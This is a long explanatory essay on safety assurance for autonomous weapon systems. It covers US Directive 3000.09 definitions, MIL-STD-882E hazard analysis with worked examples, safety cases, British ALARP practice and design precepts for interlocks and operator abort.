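# Safety assurance for autonomous systems authorised to use force

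## What safety means for a system built to use force

An autonomous weapon system can, once a person has switched it on, pick and attack a target that no person chose. Navies have carried such weapons for decades, mostly radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and armies now want similar guns against drones. Safety assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave as required. Makers of lifts, aircraft and medical devices all do this, and their aim is easy to state because the machine should hurt nobody.

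"No harm" cannot be the safety goal for a weapon, because a missile battery can pass every test, follow every order, suffer no fault and still leave people dead when it was meant to kill them. The goal has to be to confine harm to the targets, places and times that somebody with authority approved. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, usually known as Directive 3000.09, includes this idea in its definition of weapon safety rules, which concerns "unintended death or injury" and unintended damage. The word "unintended" only has a meaning once someone has stated an intention to compare the outcome with.

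### Intended, incidental and unintended harm

In a hypothetical case, a warship is in a busy strait with its gun in automatic mode, covering an arc to the north. The radar picks up a small object coming in low and fast, and the gun fires one burst.

If the object is an attack drone and the sea behind it is empty, the burst wrecks the drone, which is the harm the captain intended. In a second case, a fishing boat is a little further along the line of fire. The captain knew that boats worked these waters but left the arc open, judging a small risk to them tolerable given what a hit would do to a crowded ship. Some rounds miss the drone and one wounds a fisherman. This is incidental harm, or collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or their property near a lawful target that the captain foresaw as possible and accepted. In a third case, there is no boat, and the object is a light aircraft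 whose pilot has strayed off course. Its speed, height and heading happen to fit the gun's target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the gun treats as a valid target. The gun fires the same burst and kills the pilot, which is unintended harm.

In all of these cases, even when the gun shoots down the light aircraft, no part breaks and its software does not malfunction. The cases differ in what was out there and what the captain had authorised, so an investigator who examined only the gun could not tell them apart. For the same reason, an engineer cannot show in advance that the gun is safe until someone has written down which objects it may attack, in which arc, and how much risk to the boats is acceptable.

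That last item is a matter of degree. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when and against whom force may be used) and the commander's intent allow. Wounding one fisherman might fall within that limit, but sinking a ferry with the same burst through the same open arc probably would not.

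Read literally, the definition also leaves out harm caused by a commander's mistaken or criminal intention, which assurance of the weapon will not catch. If a bad intelligence report persuades the captain that a ferry is a warship, and the weapon then sinks the ferry on the captain's order, the weapon has hit exactly what its commander meant it to hit.

The law of war is supposed to, and it places three basic duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the incidental harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take feasible steps to check what the target is and to spare civilians, for instance by choosing another time or weapon, or by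 calling the attack off. (Police officers work under different and much stricter rules on force.)

Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so neither the fisherman's injury nor a lucky miss would by itself determine whether the captain's decision was lawful. All of these duties bind people, so the Department of Defense places the obligation of care on those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. But a captain who cannot predict what the gun will do in automatic mode cannot judge proportionality, so meeting the legal duty depends on how the gun is engineered.

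### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after somebody has activated it. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before damage reaches an unacceptable level, including when the weapon is malfunctioning. The ship's gun is operator-supervised if a sailor sits beside it with a working stop button and enough time to press it.

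The Department of Defense describes a semi-autonomous system as "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and identify candidates, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A specific target group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because those tanks are a class rather than a specific group.

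The human's role in choosing targets determines whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Technical sophistication has almost no bearing, so a crude radar-guided gun from the 1980s can count as autonomous while a drone full of machine learning can count as semi-autonomous. Neither label is a safety rating or a prohibition. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the policy at the time did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which officers and journalists often cite as official doctrine. The policy requires both kinds of system to finish an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or request more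 input from the operator.

The directive defines failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, enemy infiltration of the supply chain and situations nobody anticipated. An enemy who fools the sensor has therefore caused a failure that the designers should have planned for, whereas most industries would treat sabotage as a security problem.

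### Firing wrongly and failing to fire

The Department of Defense adds an unusual clarification to that definition. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Without this clarification, safety could be measured only by the number of wrongful attacks, and designers could improve a weapon's score by making it less likely to fire. The safest weapon by that measure would never fire, which would make it useless and dangerous to the people relying on it for protection.

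A weapon can fail to fire when it should or fire when it should not, and two disasters in the Persian Gulf show both failures. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*. The ship carried a Phalanx, an automatic gun designed to stop such missiles, but it was in standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Human decisions lay behind both disasters, but an automatic gun can fail in the same two ways.

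A little decision theory makes the trade-off exact. Let $p$ be the probability, given the sensor reading, that the object is really attacking. Let $C_w$ be the cost of firing at something harmless and $C_m$ the cost of letting a real attacker through. Holding fire has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$, and firing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_w$, so firing is the less costly choice when

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}.$$

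If a wrongful shot counts as nine times worse than a missed attacker, the gun should fire only when $p$, the probability that the target is an attacker, exceeds 0.9. With a given sensor, raising that threshold means fewer pilots of stray aircraft are killed but more missiles get through, and lowering it does the reverse.

The probability $p$ also depends on where the ship is. As an invented example, suppose a reading is 100 times as likely to come from an attack drone as from a harmless aircraft. In a battle where half of all such objects are hostile, that reading gives $p \approx 0.99$, and the gun should fire. In a peacetime shipping lane where one in a thousand is hostile, the same reading gives $p \approx 0.09$, and the gun should not fire. A claim that a gun is safe therefore means little unless it specifies the setting.

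Better sensors ease the dilemma because they distinguish drones from aircraft more reliably, which can reduce both errors at once. The American government made a similar case against a ban in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which argued that automated targeting functions can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. They can, but the makers of a given weapon would have to demonstrate that it does. Weighing the two errors against each other also leaves out the legal duty of distinction, which forbids a commander to fire without regard to who is there, however terrible the consequences of missing an attacker would be.

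The directive treats the two errors differently. "Minimising failure" refers to wrongful attacks, while failures to fire are covered only by the phrase about meeting mission objectives. The directive gives no figure for an "acceptable" level of wrongful attacks. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

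### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification means checking whether the system meets its written requirements. If the gun must never fire outside its arc, engineers can swing it to the edge, give it a target just beyond, and check that it doesn't fire. Validation means checking whether those requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real task and place. The gun that shot down the light aircraft could have passed verification, because it fired at an object with the specified speed, height and heading. The failure was in validation, because that profile was wrong for a strait with light aircraft in it.

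Assurance is the justified confidence that people can draw from all such evidence together, and it comes in degrees. The directive calls for testing and checking that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's behaviour against enemies who adapt. This is harder to achieve than confidence in a machine such as a lift, because opponents can study how to make the weapon err.

### The systems of 2026, and where "autonomous" begins

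Missile-defence guns like the Phalanx are an old and fairly settled kind of autonomous weapon. Loitering munitions such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it, have also existed for decades. South Korea tried out a sentry gun on its border with the North in 2010. Drone use is growing, and in the war between Russia and Ukraine drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is routine in Ukraine, but a typical strike by a single small drone still takes three to six people.

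It is hard to establish whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The same paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) interprets current US policy as authorising no offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly and that projects such as an autonomous armed jet ski could cross the line. The Pentagon is preparing for more autonomy. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

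Part of the confusion comes from the word "select". The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons describes them as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating the system, which is close to the American wording. But Sari (2026) observes that there is no accepted account of what selecting a target involves. This affects how weapons such as the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps chose in July 2026, are classified. The Bullfrog detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) presents it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field. Under the directive, though, a semi-autonomous weapon may also detect, track and aim, so the Bullfrog's category depends on whether a marine picks the drone it shoots at.

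The directive's wording adds to the difficulty. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker activates. The label can therefore depend on what the crew does rather than on the missile's design, and if the crew fires carelessly, the missile will home in on whatever is in view.

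Tan illustrates the same weakness with a scenario. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation looks like a specific target group, which would make the swarm semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt for them one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and the directive does not settle whether this is allowed. For safety purposes, the scenario is more useful than the label because it shows that an assessor would need to know how long ago a person last made a decision and how much could have changed since.

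Others think the definition covers the wrong thing. CSIS argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones already selects and engages targets, or soon will, and should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current reading, officials examine the drone but may not examine the software that chose its target. The proposal is attractive for assurance because a drone that works perfectly will still carry out a bad assignment. But it is also broad, covering any software agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which could include software used well before an attack, in intelligence analysis and planning.

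Governments also disagree about the human part of the definition. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that US diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" instead, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Tan finds that phrase equally ambiguous, although it sounds stricter. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 directive for unclear key terms and for some of its changes to the definitions. The change from "human operator" in the 2012 version to "operator" in the current one matters less than it might seem, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

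These definitions may not last. A presidential order of June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The wording determines which weapons need approval from the department's most senior officials and which go through ordinary procurement, but the ship's gun would be just as dangerous to a light aircraft under any definition.

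## Finding the hazards and arguing that the system is safe enough

American engineers follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, when they look for ways a weapon could harm the wrong people. It covers all military equipment, from trucks to missiles. According to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), the lead engineer on a Pentagon program has to apply it. The standard defines a mishap as an unintended death, injury or loss, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one.

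The process has eight steps. A team plans the work, lists the hazards, rates the risk of each, lists possible controls, applies some of them and checks that they work. Someone senior enough then accepts the remaining risk, and the program office keeps looking for new hazards until the system is scrapped. A shared log records the status of every hazard from discovery to acceptance.

### One hazard, from cause to remaining risk

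Suppose the warship is back in the strait with its gun in automatic mode. A coastguard helicopter flies in low and fast to pick up an injured fisherman, and its speed, height and heading fit the gun's target profile. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The mishap would be the gun shooting down the helicopter. The hazard is the condition that makes this possible: the gun is in automatic mode and a helicopter in its arc fits the profile. The team also records the possible causes, because each needs a different control. The profile may include low speeds because some attack drones fly no faster than a helicopter. The helicopter's transponder, which broadcasts its identity, may be broken. The bridge crew may know about the rescue but forget to tell the gun crew.

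Next the team rates severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, and losses of at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover smaller injuries and losses. Shooting down the helicopter is Catastrophic. One possible death is enough for that rating, so a helicopter with a crew of four is rated the same as an airliner with 290 people on board.

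To rate probability, suppose that a helicopter crosses the arc of the active gun twice a year, that the ship serves for 25 years, and that one helicopter in ten fits the profile. Without further controls, the gun would fire on about five helicopters in the ship's life. The standard's word for something that will happen several times in an item's life is Probable. The Department of Defense combines the two ratings in a matrix:

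| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely at some point) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never happen) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

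The helicopter hazard starts out as High. The team now works down a list of controls, from the most effective kind to the least.

The first option is to eliminate the hazard. The navy could remove the automatic mode, but sailors firing by hand would be too slow against missiles, so the team rejects this. The second option is to change the design so that the mishap is rarer or less severe. A narrower target profile might cut the share of helicopters that fit it from one in ten to one in fifty, which leaves about one shooting per ship. That rate counts as Occasional, and the risk is still High. A higher minimum speed would protect more helicopters but let the slower attack drones through.

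The next option is an engineered device. The team adds an interlock, a check that blocks firing until a set condition is met. This one blocks firing at any target that is broadcasting a rescue aircraft's code. If it fails for one helicopter in fifty, mostly because of dead transponders, the expected number of shootings falls to 0.02 per ship. That rate is classed as Remote, which lowers the risk to Serious.

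Warning devices rank below interlocks, and procedures and training come last. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could kill someone, and no amount of either justifies calling a hazard eliminated. Suppose the team adds an alarm that sounds when the gun locks on to something slow, and a rule that the bridge must tell the gun crew about every rescue. If together they prevent three-quarters of the remaining shootings, the figure falls to 0.005, or one ship in 200.

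The risk is still Serious. None of these controls makes a burst of gunfire less deadly to the crew, so the severity is unchanged. To reach Medium, the team would have to show that a shooting was Improbable, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million, 5,000 times lower than the current figure. At the current probability, a fleet of 60 such ships would have about a one-in-four chance that some ship shoots down a rescue helicopter during its service.

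Even that figure is probably too low, because multiplying the rates assumes that the controls fail independently. An electrical fault that disables the helicopter's transponder may also disable its radio, and then the bridge has nothing to pass on to the gun crew. An enemy can also exploit the interlock, because it would protect an attacking drone that broadcasts a rescue code.

Somebody then has to formally accept the remaining risk before the navy exposes anyone to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive over a group of programs accepts Serious ones, and the program's own manager accepts the rest. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the weapon's users with equal rank must also agree, but the standard does not require anyone to represent the helicopter crew.

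### Why software gets different treatment

Some of the rates in the helicopter example describe software, and those are the hardest to defend. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. For software, teams therefore replace probability with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. They combine this with severity to get an index from 1 to 5, which sets how much checking they must do:

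| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no planned way to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: needs someone or something else to complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
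| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2, the team can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing.

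The safety standard defines "autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09. The ship's gun is autonomous under the directive, but its software may be only semi-autonomous under the standard if a sailor has time to stop the gun. Both categories lead to index 1 for a gun that can kill, so the required work is the same. To avoid the code analysis, the designers would have to make each shot depend on a separate person or device, with independent backups.

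A program can also skip the analysis, but the team must then record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, and so on down. The program manager decides whether to pay for the missing analysis or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. This rule has the merit of treating ignorance about the software as a danger in itself, but it also lets a program that is short of time have the risk signed off instead of doing the analysis.

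Machine learning fits this scheme badly. The standard counts data as part of software, so a neural network's learned numbers are presumably included, but an analyst can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them. Engineers can analyse the code that runs the network and still not know whether it will mistake a helicopter for a drone. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a presentation on US Army aviation software, described the policies that AI and other rapid changes had brought as "lacking detailed guidance". *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues more broadly that the standard offers little on which controls suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry's safety standard.

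### Harm that may not count as a mishap

The standard defines a mishap as unintended, so sinking an enemy ship does not count as one. Hazard analysts can therefore set aside the harm the gun is meant to do and study everything else it might hit. The standard separately defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury. No loaded gun could meet that definition, because it makes no exception for intended harm.

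It is less clear whether incidental harm counts as a mishap, because the definition does not settle whether a foreseen injury, like the fisherman's, is "unintentional". It counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but has no matching clause for people. On a strict reading, an oil spill from a planned strike belongs in the matrix, even though a civilian death from the same strike may not.

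A failure to fire is also hard to fit into the standard, because if the gun lets a drone through and sailors die, the enemy intended those deaths. The standard handles this mostly by requiring engineers to reduce risk only as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. A team can therefore reject a control that would weaken the gun's defence of the ship, much as the helicopter team did, but the matrix does not show how much that decision protects the sailors.

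The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to take more account of civilians. Hales (2023) lists the changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The amendment defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations, regardless of intent. It also adds reducing civilian harm to the examples of requirements that a program should identify and pass on to its suppliers. The plan behind the amendment called for features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, or a warhead with adjustable power. Hales does not list any change to the definition of a mishap. A designer may therefore have to build in an abort command without ever rating the civilian deaths that commanders expect from a normal attack.

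A full revision, 882F, has been slow to arrive. American law requires agencies to use industry standards where practical, so a Pentagon working group first looked for an industry replacement. It identified 31 candidates, found one worth evaluating, and rejected it in December 2022. Hales reports that the candidate had no mandatory risk matrix, no requirement for approval before exposing people to a hazard, and no contractually binding language, among other problems. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. At that point 882F still needed the group's recommendation and a standards council's approval, and the Air Force planned to prepare it in increments, with an 882G to follow. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue lists the 2023 amendment as the latest issue.

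### The safety case

A complete hazard log shows that a team followed the process, but a reader may still not see why the result is good enough. A safety case explains why, using a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed, each after its own disasters. Regulators set the goal and leave the makers to show how they meet it, because detailed rules tend to lag behind the technology.

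Most safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that someone can check, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

The main claim for the ship's gun might be that, in automatic mode in this strait, it is safe enough for passing aircraft. Nobody can test that directly, so the team splits it into claims about airliners, light aircraft and rescue helicopters. The helicopter claim leads to one the team can test, that the interlock blocks fire at any aircraft broadcasting a rescue code. The argument also needs a claim that no other kinds of aircraft fly there. If a tour company starts flying seaplanes across the strait, the main claim may be false even though every test result is still correct.

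Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote a set of templates for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for a system that uses machine learning, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time. In the hazard template, for example, the team argues that its analysis found all the relevant scenarios and all the possible controls, and that qualified people did the work. Bloomfield and colleagues offer the templates as "scaffolding" for a team's own thinking, so a team that only fills in the blanks is misusing them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call the set influential. Much of the templates' illustrative material concerns autonomous road vehicles, so a weapons team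 would have to add its own material on the enemy, the rules on force and the intended targets.

The University of York publishes a more procedural method called SACE. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide it into eight stages. The team:

1. defines the context in which the system may operate on its own, and justifies that definition;
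2. looks for hazardous scenarios, including those that arise from the system's own decisions;
3. writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to avoid them;
4. turns the concept into safety requirements;
5. justifies the design against those requirements;
6. finds and manages failures that the design could introduce;
7. shows that the system stays safe enough outside its defined context;
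8. verifies the result.

The seventh stage is harder for a weapon than for most machines. A self-driving car that strays outside its approved context can usually slow down and pull over. The gun's equivalent is to hold fire, but that does little to minimise risk if a missile is approaching. A team would have to decide in advance what the gun should do if, for example, the ship sails from the strait into a crowded harbour during an attack.

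SACE also does not cover operation after deployment, groups of cooperating systems (and so drone swarms), or legal and ethical questions. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". This limit is reasonable for an engineering method, but with weapons it excludes much of what people disagree about.

Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional safety case suits modern AI. A safety case relies on fixed specifications and predictable components, but developers often discover what a large AI model can do only after training it. This objection is strongest for general-purpose models. A small network that only distinguishes drones from helicopters has a narrower job, though its errors can still surprise its developers.

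### The danger of arguing only one side

An engineer whose task is to argue that a gun is safe tends to look for evidence that it is safe. For example, a team might test the interlock 500 times, find that it works every time, and put the result in the safety case. The team might never test it with a broken transponder, because the argument can be completed without that test. A hazard analyst asks how the gun could kill the wrong person, and so at least has a reason to look for evidence that it is unsafe.

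Bloomfield and colleagues respond to this by writing the doubts into the case. They call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example that all 500 tests used working transponders. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, for example that on an earlier voyage the gun locked on to a helicopter that was broadcasting the right code. The team has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. It can also write a counter-case, which argues as strongly as possible that the gun is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in their own templates.

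The reply answers the charge that safety cases are inherently one-sided, but it does not ensure that anyone looks hard for problems. If the people who wrote the case also choose the defeaters, they can pick ones they know how to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt but do not cover techniques for reducing it. They also describe calculating how much confidence remains, given a set of doubts, as a research topic. A separate team with the time and authority to challenge the argument would probably help more than a better template.

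Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that organisations adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible. They also warn that producing a safety case can become a paper exercise, as it did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

### How safe is safe enough in Britain

British practice has an answer to the question that SACE leaves open: risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In British law this means that the people responsible must keep adding controls until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. As a rough formula, they should adopt a control when

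$$C \le g\,v\,\Delta N,$$

where $C$ is its cost, $\Delta N$ is the number of deaths it can be expected to prevent, $v$ is the value placed on preventing one death, and $g$ is a factor above 1 that tilts the decision towards safety.

Suppose the helicopter from the earlier example has a crew of four, $v$ is £2 million and $g$ is 3. The interlock cuts the expected shootings from 1 to 0.02 per ship, which saves 3.92 lives, so the navy should install it at any price up to about £23.5 million a ship. A second radar that halves the final figure of 0.005 saves only 0.01 lives, which justifies spending up to £60,000. If the radar costs £10 million, the navy can leave it out and still meet the test.

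ALARP requires a team to adopt any cheap and useful control, however low the risk already is, whereas a team using the American matrix could reach Medium and feel little pressure to reduce the risk further. The formula is harder to apply when a control creates a danger of its own. If the interlock makes it easier for a drone to hit the ship, the calculation should also include the sailors who could be killed, and their number depends on what the enemy does.

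The Ministry of Defence assigns these decisions to duty holders, who are officers and officials personally responsible for a risk to life. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) describes how this works in the Royal Navy. More serious risks must be approved by more senior duty holders. A captain can manage minor departures from the safety rules, and in an emergency can deliberately break them without asking permission, but is then accountable whatever the risk to life.

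Duty holders rely on two separate assurances. Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a machine is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies it. Training authorities ensure that the crew can "operate safely", and the captain makes sure they do. Spayne and colleagues compare this with British roads, where a car must pass an inspection and the driver needs a licence.

### When the weapon is also the operator

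Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer who studied the subject for a doctorate at Cranfield University, thinks this division no longer works once a system is autonomous. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use a handgun to explain why. Its design and maintenance certificates show that it is safe to operate, and the soldier's training gives grounds to expect sound decisions about when to pull the trigger. If software in the gun makes that decision instead, neither assurance covers it. Training authorities know how to teach and examine people but not how to check the data used to train an AI model. Equipment authorities can certify ordinary software, but their usual methods do not work on a model whose decisions they cannot predict. Spayne and colleagues propose a third assurance for this overlap between equipment and operator, that a weapon is "safe to operate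 itself safely". The existing two would still cover the ordinary hardware and the people around it.

The diagnosis seems right, and the American software rules have a similar gap. But the comparison with a trained soldier has limits. A thousand drones with the same model will all make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. A soldier is also personally accountable for a wrongful shot, and Spayne and colleagues count the lack of such accountability among the reasons why an autonomous system will struggle to meet the ALARP test.

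The project included 20 interviews with people from the Ministry of Defence and industry. Spayne and colleagues found that most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones, even though they knew weapons such as the Phalanx in detail. Differing definitions may partly explain this. Spayne and colleagues reserve "autonomous" for systems that use AI to reach decisions nobody could set out in a table of rules, whereas a Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the American directive. The interviewees all agreed that crews should be able to turn the level of autonomy up and down. Some described developers of autonomous ships and cars who had left out manual controls, and then had to put them back or abandon trials. The interviews are good evidence of confusion inside the ministry, but they cannot show that the proposed assurance would identify a dangerous weapon.

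The proposal has eight layers. The innermost are the individual computations, the software architecture and the platform. Around them are the other systems and people that the weapon deals with, the operating environment, the data, live monitoring during deployment, and the effect on communities where the weapon operates. The team reviews all eight at every step of the weapon's life, from preparing the organisation to disposal. One step is a go/no-go decision, when the team asks whether the project is feasible and whether the system needs to be autonomous, given the cost. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never pass, and in 2024 they judged that it was not viable to buy autonomous systems as the rule rather than the exception.

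That go/no-go question may be the most useful part, because asking it takes little effort and could remove a hazard altogether. The innermost layer looks much weaker. It calls for assurance of every computation "where reasonably practicable", but Spayne and colleagues note that complex systems contain billions of computations. For a neural network, it is also hard to see what checking them one by one would establish.

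A weapon that passes would at first receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. Full accreditation would follow long and consistently safe use, much as new drivers and junior officers earn trust, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time. But a ship may go years without encountering a real attacker or a stray helicopter, so a clean record for its gun could mean only that nothing difficult has happened, and rare errors take very large samples to detect. During the interim period, people near the gun would bear the risk of a system that its assessors did not yet fully trust.

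Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* reports that no British policy covers the overlap between certifying machines and assessing people. It also reports that the proposal set off "fierce debate" at conferences and was later tested in workshops. In an October 2025 answer to Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard said the Defence Maritime Regulator was drafting options to support autonomy at sea and would present them by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Navy*, 2025). All of them would use the Royal Navy's freedom to depart from civilian maritime law.

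## Controlling the parts that can release force

The team that worried about the rescue helicopter added one interlock to the ship's gun. A weapon normally needs several, because it can hurt someone only after it has been powered, armed, given a target, authorised to fire and fired, in that order. Engineers put a check between each step and the next so that a single fault or mistaken button press cannot fire the weapon.

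The Department of Defense has twice published advisory principles for these checks. *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) contains 30 precepts, short statements of what a safe design or procedure should achieve, and *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36. For the first guide, a team reviewed more than 115 policies, standards and similar documents to see which precepts already had official backing, and found that twelve had none. Those twelve included keeping power away from the weapon, preventing uncommanded fire, letting an operator abort, and requiring two separate messages before a shot.

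The wording has softened since then. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018) presented a draft under which the operator "must have the ability" to abort a mission. The final version recommends this only "if appropriate and feasible". A practical reason for the change is that an underwater drone may be out of contact for hours. A program that departs from a precept should still record why, and the official who accepts the program's risks should approve the departure.

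### From power-on to firing and back

Suppose the warship also has a drone that carries one missile and can land back on deck. When the crew switch it on, they should treat it as unsafe until they verify that it is in a safe state, with its propulsion off and its weapon disabled. A state is safe if its risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where. An armed missile is therefore unsafe in storage, but during an attack it counts as safe "except to the enemy", as the Department of Defense puts it.

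Under the 2007 definition, an armed weapon has only one barrier left, the function that starts the attack, so a stray fire signal would set it off. Both guides therefore advise crews to load and power weapons as late as they can. Neither a short circuit nor a false radar image can launch an unpowered missile. But this caution can leave a defensive weapon unready when an attack comes. The *Stark*'s gun was in standby when the Iraqi missiles arrived, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that some users need their weapons ready as soon as possible.

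The armed drone then needs a target, which an authorised person should have defined in advance. The sensor data should carry a time stamp, and a person's approval of a target should expire after a period that suits the mission. An expiry time would help in Tan's scenario, where the tanks scatter before the drone swarm reaches them. The guide gives no figure, so a commander would have to decide how long approval for a moving tank should last.

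Permission to fire can come from a person or from what the Department of Defense calls a control entity, which may be software. Software that gives permission must apply criteria that an operator has set or checked beforehand. The department prefers a human decision, but it also accepts the launch as authorisation to fire. That is a large concession, because a drone can stay in the air for hours after its crew last looked at the situation. The protection then depends on how good the criteria are, which is a matter for the rules on when force may be used.

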